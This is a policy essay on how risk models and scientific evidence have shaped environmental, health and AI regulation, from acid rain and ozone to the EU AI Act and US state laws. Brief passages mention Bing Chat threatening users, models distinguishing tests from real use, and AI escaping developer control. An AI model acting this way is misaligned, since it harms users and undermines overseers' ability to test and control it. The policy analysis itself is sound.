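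Much of this history comes from people who built or promoted RAINS. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls it the first computer model at the centre of negotiations on a major environmental agreement, and says that a later treaty on several pollutants would have been impossible without such a model. The evidence that RAINS shaped the 1994 protocol is still strong, because most of the protocol's national limits came from one of the model's scenarios. The model's effect on pollution is much less clear. European sulphur emissions have fallen by at least 80% from their peak, but Grennfelt and colleagues note that the substantial cuts in Eastern Europe came only after communist governments fell and industry collapsed around 1990. A simpler treaty requiring the same percentage cut from every country might have achieved some of the remaining reduction.

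Hordijk (1995), in *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, also contrasts Europe with the US, where Congress acted before the integrated assessment was ready. Timing can't fully explain the difference. NAPAP's first director believed that publishing on schedule in 1985 would have kept the programme in step with legislators, but Congress was deadlocked that year and the Reagan administration opposed new controls, so the assessment would have had no agreed goal to serve. European negotiators had such a goal from 1988, and they had also helped to build the model, whereas American legislators were waiting for a report. Because all these things differed at once, the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered. The earlier commitment to act probably mattered most, because it gave negotiators a reason to ask for a model.

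Congress also chose tradable allowances, a policy that needed less modelling because legislators could set total emissions and leave companies to find the cheapest cuts. But allowances count all emissions equally, wherever they land. In the invented case, companies would cut first at B, where cuts cost only 50 a tonne, but a 10-tonne cut there would spare the lake 2 tonnes, compared with 6 at A. Legislators writing AI laws face a similar choice between a rule that follows the danger closely and a cruder one, such as a compute threshold, that they can adopt without a detailed model.

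### Ozone

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy that layer. Congress held its first hearing on the subject six months later. In 1977, while the science was still uncertain, it passed a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance whose effect on the ozone layer "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

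Pielke and Betsill argue that this clause gave later research influence over policy. In 1980 the EPA acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and proposed to freeze production, but President Reagan's appointees did not pursue the proposal. A 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought, and two members of Congress tried to remove the duty to regulate. They failed, and in 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the agency for not acting on its own conclusion. The EPA could have withdrawn the conclusion, but to defend this in court it would have needed evidence that CFCs were safe. It settled in 1985, agreeing to do more research, hold scientific workshops and support the international talks.

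NAPAP's founding law had also called for action on harmful effects, but nobody sued to enforce it. Pielke and Betsill accept that they cannot know what would have happened to CFCs without the 1977 clause. Their account of why the US rejoined the talks is still persuasive, because the lawsuit began before the discovery that many people credit with starting the action. That was the "ozone hole", a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica that British researchers reported in May 1985.

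In 1985, again without an integrated model, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which contained only vague commitments. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their production and use of CFCs. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) describes an international scientific assessment from 1985 as essential to ending ten years of deadlock. Hundreds of scientists from many countries took part, whereas earlier assessments came mostly from small national panels that other governments had less reason to trust. The new assessment projected how much ozone the world would lose under a wide range of emissions.

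The council found no evidence that reports on how ozone loss would affect people, crops and ecosystems ever mattered in the policy debate. So the science that influenced negotiators explained how emissions deplete ozone, and research on the resulting harm to people seems to have added little. If AI follows the same pattern, officials may care more about whether an AI model can help a novice make a virus than about how many deaths would follow. But negotiators in the 1980s mostly agreed that losing the ozone layer would be bad, while people still disagree about whether dangerous AI abilities would lead to disasters.

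Other factors contributed besides the assessment. The ozone hole made the public more anxious, although scientists had not yet established its cause. As late as December 1987, the EPA assumed in its proposed rule that CFCs had nothing to do with the hole. US industry also came to support international controls, which was easier because only a few large companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes.

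After the protocol, panels of engineers from the companies that used CFCs worked out how to replace them in particular products, such as insulating foam. The panels had no formal peer review and relied on experts with competing interests to catch each other's self-serving claims. The National Research Council singles them out as a conspicuous success. Their work showed governments that the next cut in CFCs was practical, which made it easier to tighten the treaty.

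### Leaded petrol

An agency can sometimes act on a risk estimate without waiting for a legislature. Oil companies had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and the EPA began to limit it in the 1970s. In 1982 the agency considered loosening the limits to help refiners, but settled on 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. In March 1985 it ordered refiners to cut lead to 0.5 grams by July and 0.1 grams by the following January, a reduction of 91% in ten months.

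An EPA analysis by Joel Schwartz and colleagues, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), was central to that decision. They used a model of the refining industry to estimate the cost of making petrol with less lead. For the health effects, they used a national survey from 1976 to 1980, in which Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37% as the amount of lead in petrol fell. They used this relationship to predict how many fewer children would have dangerous blood lead levels, and then estimated the savings on medical care and special teaching.

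They estimated that the rule would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986. The benefits included about $600 million from children's health and $900 million from lower vehicle maintenance, since lead corrodes exhausts and spark plugs. Cleaner air and better fuel economy brought the total to $1.9 billion. New research also linked lead to high blood pressure in adults, and preventing the resulting illness and deaths would have added $5.9 billion. This was the largest and least certain benefit, but the other benefits exceeded the rule's cost without it.

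The analysis probably had a large effect. The same administration that had considered weaker limits in 1982 approved much stricter ones three years later, despite its general dislike of new regulation. Leaded petrol was already in decline because most new cars since 1975 had needed unleaded fuel. The rule sped up that decline, and was easier to accept because the change had already begun.

The estimate had so much influence partly because an agency was making the decision. The Clean Air Act already gave the EPA power over fuel additives, so its administrator didn't need to win a majority in Congress. A 1981 executive order told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and courts could overturn a rule if the agency failed to justify it. Legislators don't have to justify their votes in this way, so a senator from a coal state could vote against acid rain controls that would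 benefit the country as a whole, and voters at home might approve.

But the EPA did not act on its own warning about CFCs for several years in the early 1980s, until it faced a lawsuit. Agencies respond to analysis mainly when their leaders want to act or the law gives them little choice.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

The pollution models had much better data than AI risk models do. European scientists had measured the chemistry of rain across several countries since the 1950s, and American doctors had tested thousands of people's blood for lead. The transport estimates in RAINS were uncertain by 10% to 30%, while estimates of ransomware damage in SaferAI's model span a factor of 200. The effect of an AI safeguard is also harder to model than the effect of a sulphur filter, because criminals look for ways around the safeguard.

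AI also changes far faster. Ten years passed between the early work on RAINS and the 1994 protocol, and the EPA could use blood tests from the 1970s to set a rule in 1985. One of the hacking tests behind SaferAI's estimates became too easy for new AI models within about a year. A model of AI risk that took ten years to build would describe systems that nobody used any more.

AI also has no equivalent of the critical load, which scientists could use to estimate how much acid a lake can take before its fish die. Nobody has established how much hacking ability a society can withstand. Anterola and colleagues have proposed a threshold for hacking ability, but it rests on judgement much more than the critical loads did.

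Comparisons between options may carry over to AI risk modelling better than totals do. RAINS's builders preferred relative results to absolute ones because some errors affect both sides of a comparison and cancel out. Suppose one safeguard would stop 40% of attempted AI-assisted attacks and another would stop 10%. If the attempts are equally damaging, the first would prevent four times as much harm whether criminals make ten attempts a year or a thousand. Modellers could therefore rank safeguards without knowing the number of attempts, though they would need that number to show that either safeguard was worth its cost.

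Congress could also copy the 1977 ozone clause by requiring an agency to act once AI models show a particular dangerous ability, and by letting outsiders sue if it doesn't. Later evaluations would then have legal consequences even under an administration that wanted to ignore them. Drafters would have to define the trigger broadly, as the ozone clause did, because any specific test named in the law could be out of date within a year.

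None of these models led an unwilling legislature to pass a law. European governments had already committed to cutting sulphur, and the EPA already had power over lead. The ozone clause comes closest, since Congress took up the subject within months of a scientific warning and legislated three years later. But Congress was responding to a new explanation of how a common product could cause serious harm, years before anyone could confidently estimate the size of that harm.

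## Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Congress passed its 1977 clause on the ozone layer while scientists still disagreed about the danger. Many AI researchers think legislators should ask for firmer evidence before they restrict AI. Critics reply that such evidence may come only after a disaster, and that some industries have called for more research mainly to delay regulation.

The dispute affects how much a better risk model would help. If legislators are sincerely waiting for evidence, a good model might be enough to get a law passed, but if they are using uncertainty as an excuse, they can answer each new study by asking for another.

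### How much evidence a law needs

In September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues (2024) published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law could do more harm than good if its drafters did not clearly understand the risk. They also noted that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in US and EU rules.

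In the meantime, they wanted researchers and officials to agree on a "blueprint" that set out responses to possible developments, such as a new AI ability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make biological weapons much easier to build could still agree on what to do if it does.

The newsletter Transformer pointed out that this resembles an "if-then commitment", a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical weapons, its developer would release it only if safeguards reliably prevented determined users from getting that advice. It suggests that anyone who sincerely wants evidence-based rules should be able to say what evidence would justify action.

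Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased towards some risks over others, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also find it easier to study how a model behaves in a test than how it affects society.

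A good safety record may be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time (0.9^9). Legislators who consider only harms that have already happened will therefore tend to neglect new and rare ones.

Casper and colleagues also object that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies that AI laws might affect. A note was later added to the article that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but in Crawford and Sobel's model of expert advice, legislators can allow for an adviser's bias only if they know about it.

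The reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they work. Banning the release of a dangerous model would be a substantive rule, while requiring developers to assess risks and report incidents would be a process rule. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

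The two sides largely agree about process rules. Bommasani and colleagues demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and their 2024 article also favoured transparency and incident reporting. Bommasani then became a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report said that evidence should include predictions as well as observed harms, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

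| Subject | Bommasani's two groups | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Testing by developers and outsiders before release | Compulsory internal and independent assessments |
| Public information | More disclosure of safety practices and test results | Redacted documents for the public and full ones for government |
| Registration | A register of capable models might help | Developers must register frontier models, even unreleased ones |
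| Harm after release | A system for reporting incidents | Compulsory incident reports and regular monitoring |
| Whistleblowers and outside testers | Legal protection for both | Protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of any protection for testers |
| Compute thresholds | Better evidence for the numbers, and freedom to replace them | Good enough for deciding who must report |
| Strict limits on AI | Only with strong evidence | Legislators may have good reason to postpone them |

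The two sides still disagree about how cautious to be with process rules. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks to society. That is plausible for registration, but an independent audit costs much more, and the comparison assumes that the risks are large, which is what sceptics want someone to demonstrate. Neither side says how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a ban.

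Legislators must also decide who should have to prove what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A legislator who demands proof of danger before acting sets a higher standard than these companies set for themselves. But an unnecessary law is harder to undo than an unnecessary safeguard, because repeal may take years and a company can drop a safeguard in a week.

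### Tobacco

Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and fossil fuels as industries that used demands for evidence to delay regulation. The record on tobacco is unusually complete because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents.

In *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, Proctor describes five studies from 1950 that linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1953 researchers produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. That December the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. Their plan included calling for "more research" to settle a supposed controversy.

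The companies' scientists were much less doubtful. In 1958 three scientists from British American Tobacco visited the United States and found that all but one of the experts they consulted, inside and outside the industry, believed that smoking caused cancer. In 1962 a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds privately called the evidence "overwhelming". In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, an official of the industry's trade body described a "holding strategy" of creating doubt about the charge that smoking harmed health and encouraging research as the only way to settle it.

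The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, after a review of more than 7,000 research articles. Harold Cooley, a congressman from tobacco-growing North Carolina, then proposed spending $5 million on more research, according to Proto (2015). At congressional hearings the next year, the industry presented doctors who said there was no real evidence of harm, as the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy recounts.

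Congress passed a law in 1965 that put a mild warning on cigarette packets and stopped federal agencies and the states from requiring a stronger one. For between three and four years, the law also barred them from requiring warnings in advertisements. The Byrd Center's *The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1970* says that Congress chose this pause to allow more research. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted by Friedman, says that getting Congress to override agencies became the tobacco industry's overall strategy.

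The American Cancer Society's board had unanimously acknowledged the link in 1954. Congress took 11 years from then to require a warning and 16 to ban cigarette advertising on radio and television. Proctor estimates that millions of people would have lived longer if the fall in smoking that followed the 1964 report had begun ten years earlier.

The call for research was only one cause of the delay. Tobacco-growing states had powerful representatives who would have opposed a law anyway. Many doctors also doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer. In a 1960 survey, only a third of them called smoking a major cause of the disease, and 43% smoked regularly. The industry's campaign probably contributed to these doubts. When the industry tested one of its films in the 1970s, the share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% before the film to 57.1% after, though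 nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

The history of tobacco regulation is good evidence that an industry can use a call for research to delay a law. It is weaker evidence that legislators should act on an uncertain risk, because by the late 1950s the risk was well established and smoking was already killing people. By contrast, most of the mass harm that frontier AI laws address has not happened. The tobacco case gives stronger support to the disclosure rules that Newsom's working group drew from it.

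AI companies also differ from cigarette makers in that some of their leaders publicise the dangers. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, suggests the cynical explanation that they want regulators to depend on them for solutions. Even so, AI companies tell legislators about more risks than cigarette makers ever told smokers about.

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations about insufficient evidence concern AI and which concern tobacco or the climate. The quotations are hard to tell apart. But we cannot infer a motive from the wording, because a person who sincerely doubted the evidence would use much the same words as one who was stalling.

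### Fossil fuels

Climate change is a closer match for AI because scientists predicted most of the harm before it happened. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice and rising seas. The California report also cites research showing that ExxonMobil's scientists forecast later warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer told its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

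The California report calls the companies' internal evidence conclusive, which is too strong for 1980. In 1979, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Scientists largely agreed that the planet would warm, but not on how much. Similarly, scientists now agree that AI makes some attacks easier but cannot say how much damage will follow.

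The delay on climate is harder to measure than the delay on tobacco, because the United States has never passed a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Doubt about the science was only part of the reason. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Those objections were about cost and fairness, and they resemble today's warnings about losing the AI race with China.

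In 2006 the British government's Stern Review estimated that unchecked warming would cost at least 5% of the world's economic output each year, and perhaps 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. Even so, the US Congress did not enact a limit on emissions. The House narrowly passed one in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Economists disputed some of the review's assumptions, which gave senators who wanted to doubt it a reason to do so. Even if the economists had agreed, states that produced coal and oil would still have had an interest in opposing a limit.

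### Recombinant DNA

Legislators have also been right to wait. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying cancer genes would escape and infect people, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause the most worrying experiments. After a meeting at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued safety rules in 1976 that banned some experiments and required secure laboratories for others.

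These rules did not bind private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have set up a federal commission to regulate the work.

Meanwhile, the evidence of danger grew weaker. In June 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, judged that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically cause an epidemic. The biologist Stanley Cohen reported that bacteria could join DNA from different species inside living cells, which suggested that researchers might only be copying a natural process. Scientific societies, notably the American Society for Microbiology, used such findings to lobby against the bills. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and the remaining bills lapsed in 1978. The NIH relaxed its rules the following year, and no known epidemic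 has come from this research.

The evidence is hard to separate from the lobbying. The scientists wanted to avoid regulation, and critics complained that they had presented the early findings as more reassuring than they were. The results of one of the most direct tests, in which researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus, appeared only in 1979. The scientists turned out to be right, but Congress dropped the bills before it could have been sure they were.

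Waiting was also safer than it would be for AI. Most of the laboratories had federal funding, so the NIH's rules already covered them, and the experiments involved few people outside the laboratories. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Biologists could also find out within a few years whether a bacterium survived in the gut, whereas AI researchers have to study systems that change every few months.

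### What waiting costs

An invented example shows when waiting for evidence is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a type of AI model would cause severe harm, measured at 100 units, if nobody acted. A law costing 10 units would prevent all the harm that had not yet happened. Never acting would lead to 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average, while passing the law now would cost 10 units.

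Legislators could instead wait a year for research that settles whether the risk is real. If it is real, a quarter of the harm (25 units) happens during that year, and they then pay 10 for a law that prevents the rest. If it isn't, they pay nothing. The expected cost is:

0.2 × (25 + 10) = 7

Waiting beats acting now by 3 units, because four times out of five it avoids an unnecessary law.

But the calculation assumes that legislators act on bad news. If they pass the law only half the time, the remaining 75 units of harm happen in the other half:

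0.2 × (25 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 75) = 13.5

Waiting is now worse than acting at once. If p is the chance that legislators respond, the expected loss from waiting is 20 − 13p, so waiting is better only when p is above about 77%.

The value of the research also depends on what the legislature would do without it. A legislature that could pass the law today loses 3.5 units by waiting for research that it will heed only half the time. The same research yields a gain of 6.5 units if the legislature would otherwise never act, because the expected loss falls from 20 to 13.5. Funders of risk models therefore have a stronger case for offering them to reluctant legislators than for asking willing ones to wait.

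Research seldom settles a question in a year. Suppose legislators always follow the results, but the research misses a real risk 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no risk. The missed risks raise the expected loss from waiting from 7 to 9.6 units, and the false alarms add another 0.8, bringing the total to 10.4. Acting now would then be slightly better. Bengio and colleagues say that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes missed risks a serious concern.

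Passing a law now can be better than waiting if legislators can easily repeal it. If only 2 of its 10 units of cost fall in the first year, they could pass it now and repeal it if the research finds no risk. The expected cost would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, about half the cost of waiting. Even if they repealed an unnecessary law only half the time, the expected cost would be 6.8.

Dean Ball's worry that early AI laws will be hard to undo is therefore an important objection, though Colorado's experience counts against it. The effects of delay can also be hard to undo. The California report describes how engineers built the early internet for a small, trusted community, leaving security weaknesses that became very expensive to fix once everyone depended on it.

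### Laws that produce evidence

Process rules give policymakers a way to learn more without simply waiting. Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for such rules and found that in February 2025 the United States fully met only one, having a government institute for AI safety. California's SB 53 has since addressed at least four others for large developers, through risk assessments, safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points AI researchers agree on, also recommends that policymakers require frontier developers to report information that would help research.

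Compulsory records matter because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later hurt the company in court. If every developer must keep such records, a judge could compare one company's precautions with another's. Opponents may fear that the records will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

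How much a reporting law reveals depends on its definitions. SB 53's clause on loss of control excludes cases where a model escapes control but hurts nobody. Legislators hoping to act before a disaster would most want evidence of these near misses.

The 1965 cigarette law was partly a law of this kind. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, it required one government department to report to Congress every year on the health effects of smoking, and the Federal Trade Commission to report on advertising and recommend legislation. But it also stopped the states and the commission from acting on what they learned. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a similar combination of federal disclosure rules and limits on state laws, which would produce evidence but reduce the number of governments that could respond to it.

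In the invented example, if a reporting law costs 1 unit and shortens the wait for an answer from a year to six months, only 12.5 units of harm happen during that wait.

| Choice | Cost if legislators always act on bad news | Cost if they act half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 20 | 20 |
| Pass the full law now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year for research | 7 | 13.5 |
| Pass the reporting law first | 5.5 | 13.25 |

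The reporting law is the best choice if legislators respond reliably. If they respond only half the time, getting the answer sooner lowers the expected cost by a mere quarter of a unit compared with waiting. Legislators could do much better by including a trigger that automatically imposes safeguards once a model shows a specified ability. If the trigger raised the chance of a response from 50% to 90%, the expected cost would fall from 13.25 to about 7.

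A trigger needs political support before the danger is proven, when support is hardest to find. Someone also has to choose which ability sets it off. In 2024, Transformer argued that it was premature to write particular triggers into law because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them. Better risk models could help with that choice by showing which abilities would lead to the most harm.

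## What regulators need after a law is passed: the EU AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had agreed on how to measure the largest dangers it covers. Officials must now judge whether companies have assessed those dangers properly. These officials may find a risk model more useful than legislators do, because they already have the power to act on its results.

### How general-purpose models came into the law

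The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by intended use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example, and almost none for spam filters. Miles Brundage, who once headed policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball recall in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* that "AI" then mostly meant narrow systems, such as software that checks products in factories. The proposal had no obvious place for one model that could screen applicants, write code and answer questions about chemistry.

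ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the text. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties on the models themselves. That November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead, with no fines at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising young developers, were lobbying against binding rules. Under a compromise reached in December, all general-purpose models would need some documentation, but only those with "systemic risk" would need safety tests and incident reports. The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them.

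The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the EU threshold (CSET 2025). According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is safe despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops. New analysis can therefore lead to a change in the threshold more easily than in California, where a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

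Experts had little visible influence on the original number, which was not based on any published estimate of harm. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the whole Act for relying too little on empirical evidence and for not weighing risks against benefits. Academics also had few chances to make their case to the Commission. In 2023, its senior officials held one meeting on AI with academics and ten with Google, according to figures in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. These figures exclude meetings with Parliament and the national governments, which were deciding the text by then.

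Experts had much more say over the details. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how developers can comply. Nine independent experts led the work on its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). More than a thousand people and organisations gave feedback, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

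In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought the text was improving but complained of an "insane schedule". He wished Parliament had asked for the work to start when it passed the Act. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, Hugging Face objected that some of the listed risks lacked scientific consensus or evidence, and that working on them would divert effort from better-documented harms. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's systems has since provided evidence for two of the risks in the final code, cyberattacks and loss of control.

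### What the Code asks of developers

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The safety chapter sets out five steps for a model with systemic risk.

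1. The company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It also looks for others, and writes scenarios showing how each could happen.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, building a risk model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its methods must be "at least state-of-the-art".
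3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. To do this, it defines measurable tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and allows a safety margin.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it.
5. It sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision, describe the risk modelling and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months.

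Companies must also report serious incidents. The deadline is two days if a model helps to disrupt critical infrastructure, five days for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike California's clause on loss of control, the five-day rule would cover a hack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

The second step is the most explicit requirement for risk modelling in any AI law so far, but a company can meet it without giving a number. Samwald and colleagues accept a verbal estimate, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Suppose one developer uses those words for a 2% chance of €100 million in damage, and another uses them for a 20% chance of €1 billion. The expected losses are €2 million and €200 million, but the AI Office could not tell from the words alone which model deserved more attention.

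Companies also choose their own acceptable level of risk. They must justify it to the AI Office, but the Code contains no figure for officials to compare it with. Tiers based on a model's abilities, like the hacking threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, avoid some of the uncertainty in damage estimates, but someone still has to explain why one tier is safe enough and the next is not.

### Duties that outran the methods

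Before the Code existed, *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared laws and policies in the EU, the US and China with the methods available to carry them out. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but for many dangers no evaluation existed, and researchers were unsure how far to trust the evaluations that did exist. Developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, but nobody had a way to verify that a large training run was taking place. Governments also employed too few people with technical skills. Anka Reuel later had a chance to help fill these gaps as one of the nine experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter.

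*A Call for Better Risk Modelling* (Jan and Charbel, 2025) describes a newer gap, which the Code itself created. Its co-author Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in his case for advocacy, also allowed that risk models could help regulators apply EU rules.

They found fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A Google Scholar search for AI risk modelling gave 123 results, compared with 10,300 for AI evaluation. They listed AI escaping from inside a company and large-scale political manipulation using AI among the dangers that still needed a proper model.

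They mainly argue that outsiders can raise the legal standard by publishing better methods. The Code defines the state of the art as research that goes beyond what developers already accept as best practice. If a university team develops a better way to model cyberattacks, companies should in theory have to use it, and the AI Office should keep their models off the market if they don't.

The company could reply that its own method suits its model better, and the AI Office might have to defend its view in court. Its case would be much stronger if experts had already agreed on the best method, so Jan and Charbel recommend workshops and surveys to find out where experts agree. They also acknowledge that experts and skilled forecasters can differ by a factor of about 100 on the size of a risk.

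Some of the gaps have narrowed since.

| Missing in 2024 or 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Many more exist, but new models quickly outgrow them and can sometimes recognise a test |
| Risk models of catastrophic harm | SaferAI has modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, while Anterola and colleagues still found the evidence on biological attacks too thin for a number |
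| A standard for protecting a model from theft | The Code tells companies to plan for threats that include ten skilled hackers with several months and up to €1 million |
| A way to check how much computation a developer used | Still missing |
| Technical staff in government | The AI Office has a safety team and a panel of outside experts |

The evidence for the fourth row comes from a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The letter's signatories, who include Segerie's think tank, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and evaluation results.

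Outside groups have done some of the work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote a sample safety framework showing how a company could carry out the Code's requirements. Segerie's group is helping to develop tests for harmful manipulation in response to the AI Office's request for evaluations. Segerie accepts that much of the research that would have helped with the Code has come too slowly. The law created a demand for this work before enough people were doing it, much as the commitment to cut sulphur created a demand for RAINS.

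### Similar tasks in the United States

Illinois will soon need people who can judge a frontier developer's safety work, because its annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The trade group TechNet said there was no agreed test of a good safety assessment, and rules that can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company cannot supply one.

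Auditors may also find it hard to be independent, because the duty covers only the largest frontier developers and so gives them few clients. If a specialist firm audited four of these developers for equal fees, each would provide a quarter of its income, and the firm would have a reason to avoid upsetting any of them. A published standard would help by making a lenient verdict harder to defend.

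Under Europe's Code, a company can go without an outside evaluation if it searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, but it must justify this to the AI Office. This exemption is fair to the company, but it removes the check where expertise is scarcest. Training more evaluators would therefore make the rule stricter without changing the law.

The June 2026 executive order gives the US federal government a narrower task. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The agencies mostly need good evaluations for this, but also some idea of how much damage a given level of ability could cause.

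Outside researchers cannot correct a classified test, and the agencies could widen or narrow the definition without telling the public. The order's early-access scheme is voluntary, so a poor threshold would do less harm than it would in a binding law. In Europe, by contrast, a researcher can read the Code, publish a better method and argue that companies must adopt it.

### The first months of enforcement

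The EU's rules apply in stages. AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the dates for general-purpose models, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the later changes.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for new models |
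| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates |

The last two sets of rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were late, though companies had also lobbied for a pause. The delay is fairly good evidence that unfinished technical work can hold up a law after it has passed. The rules on frontier models were not delayed.

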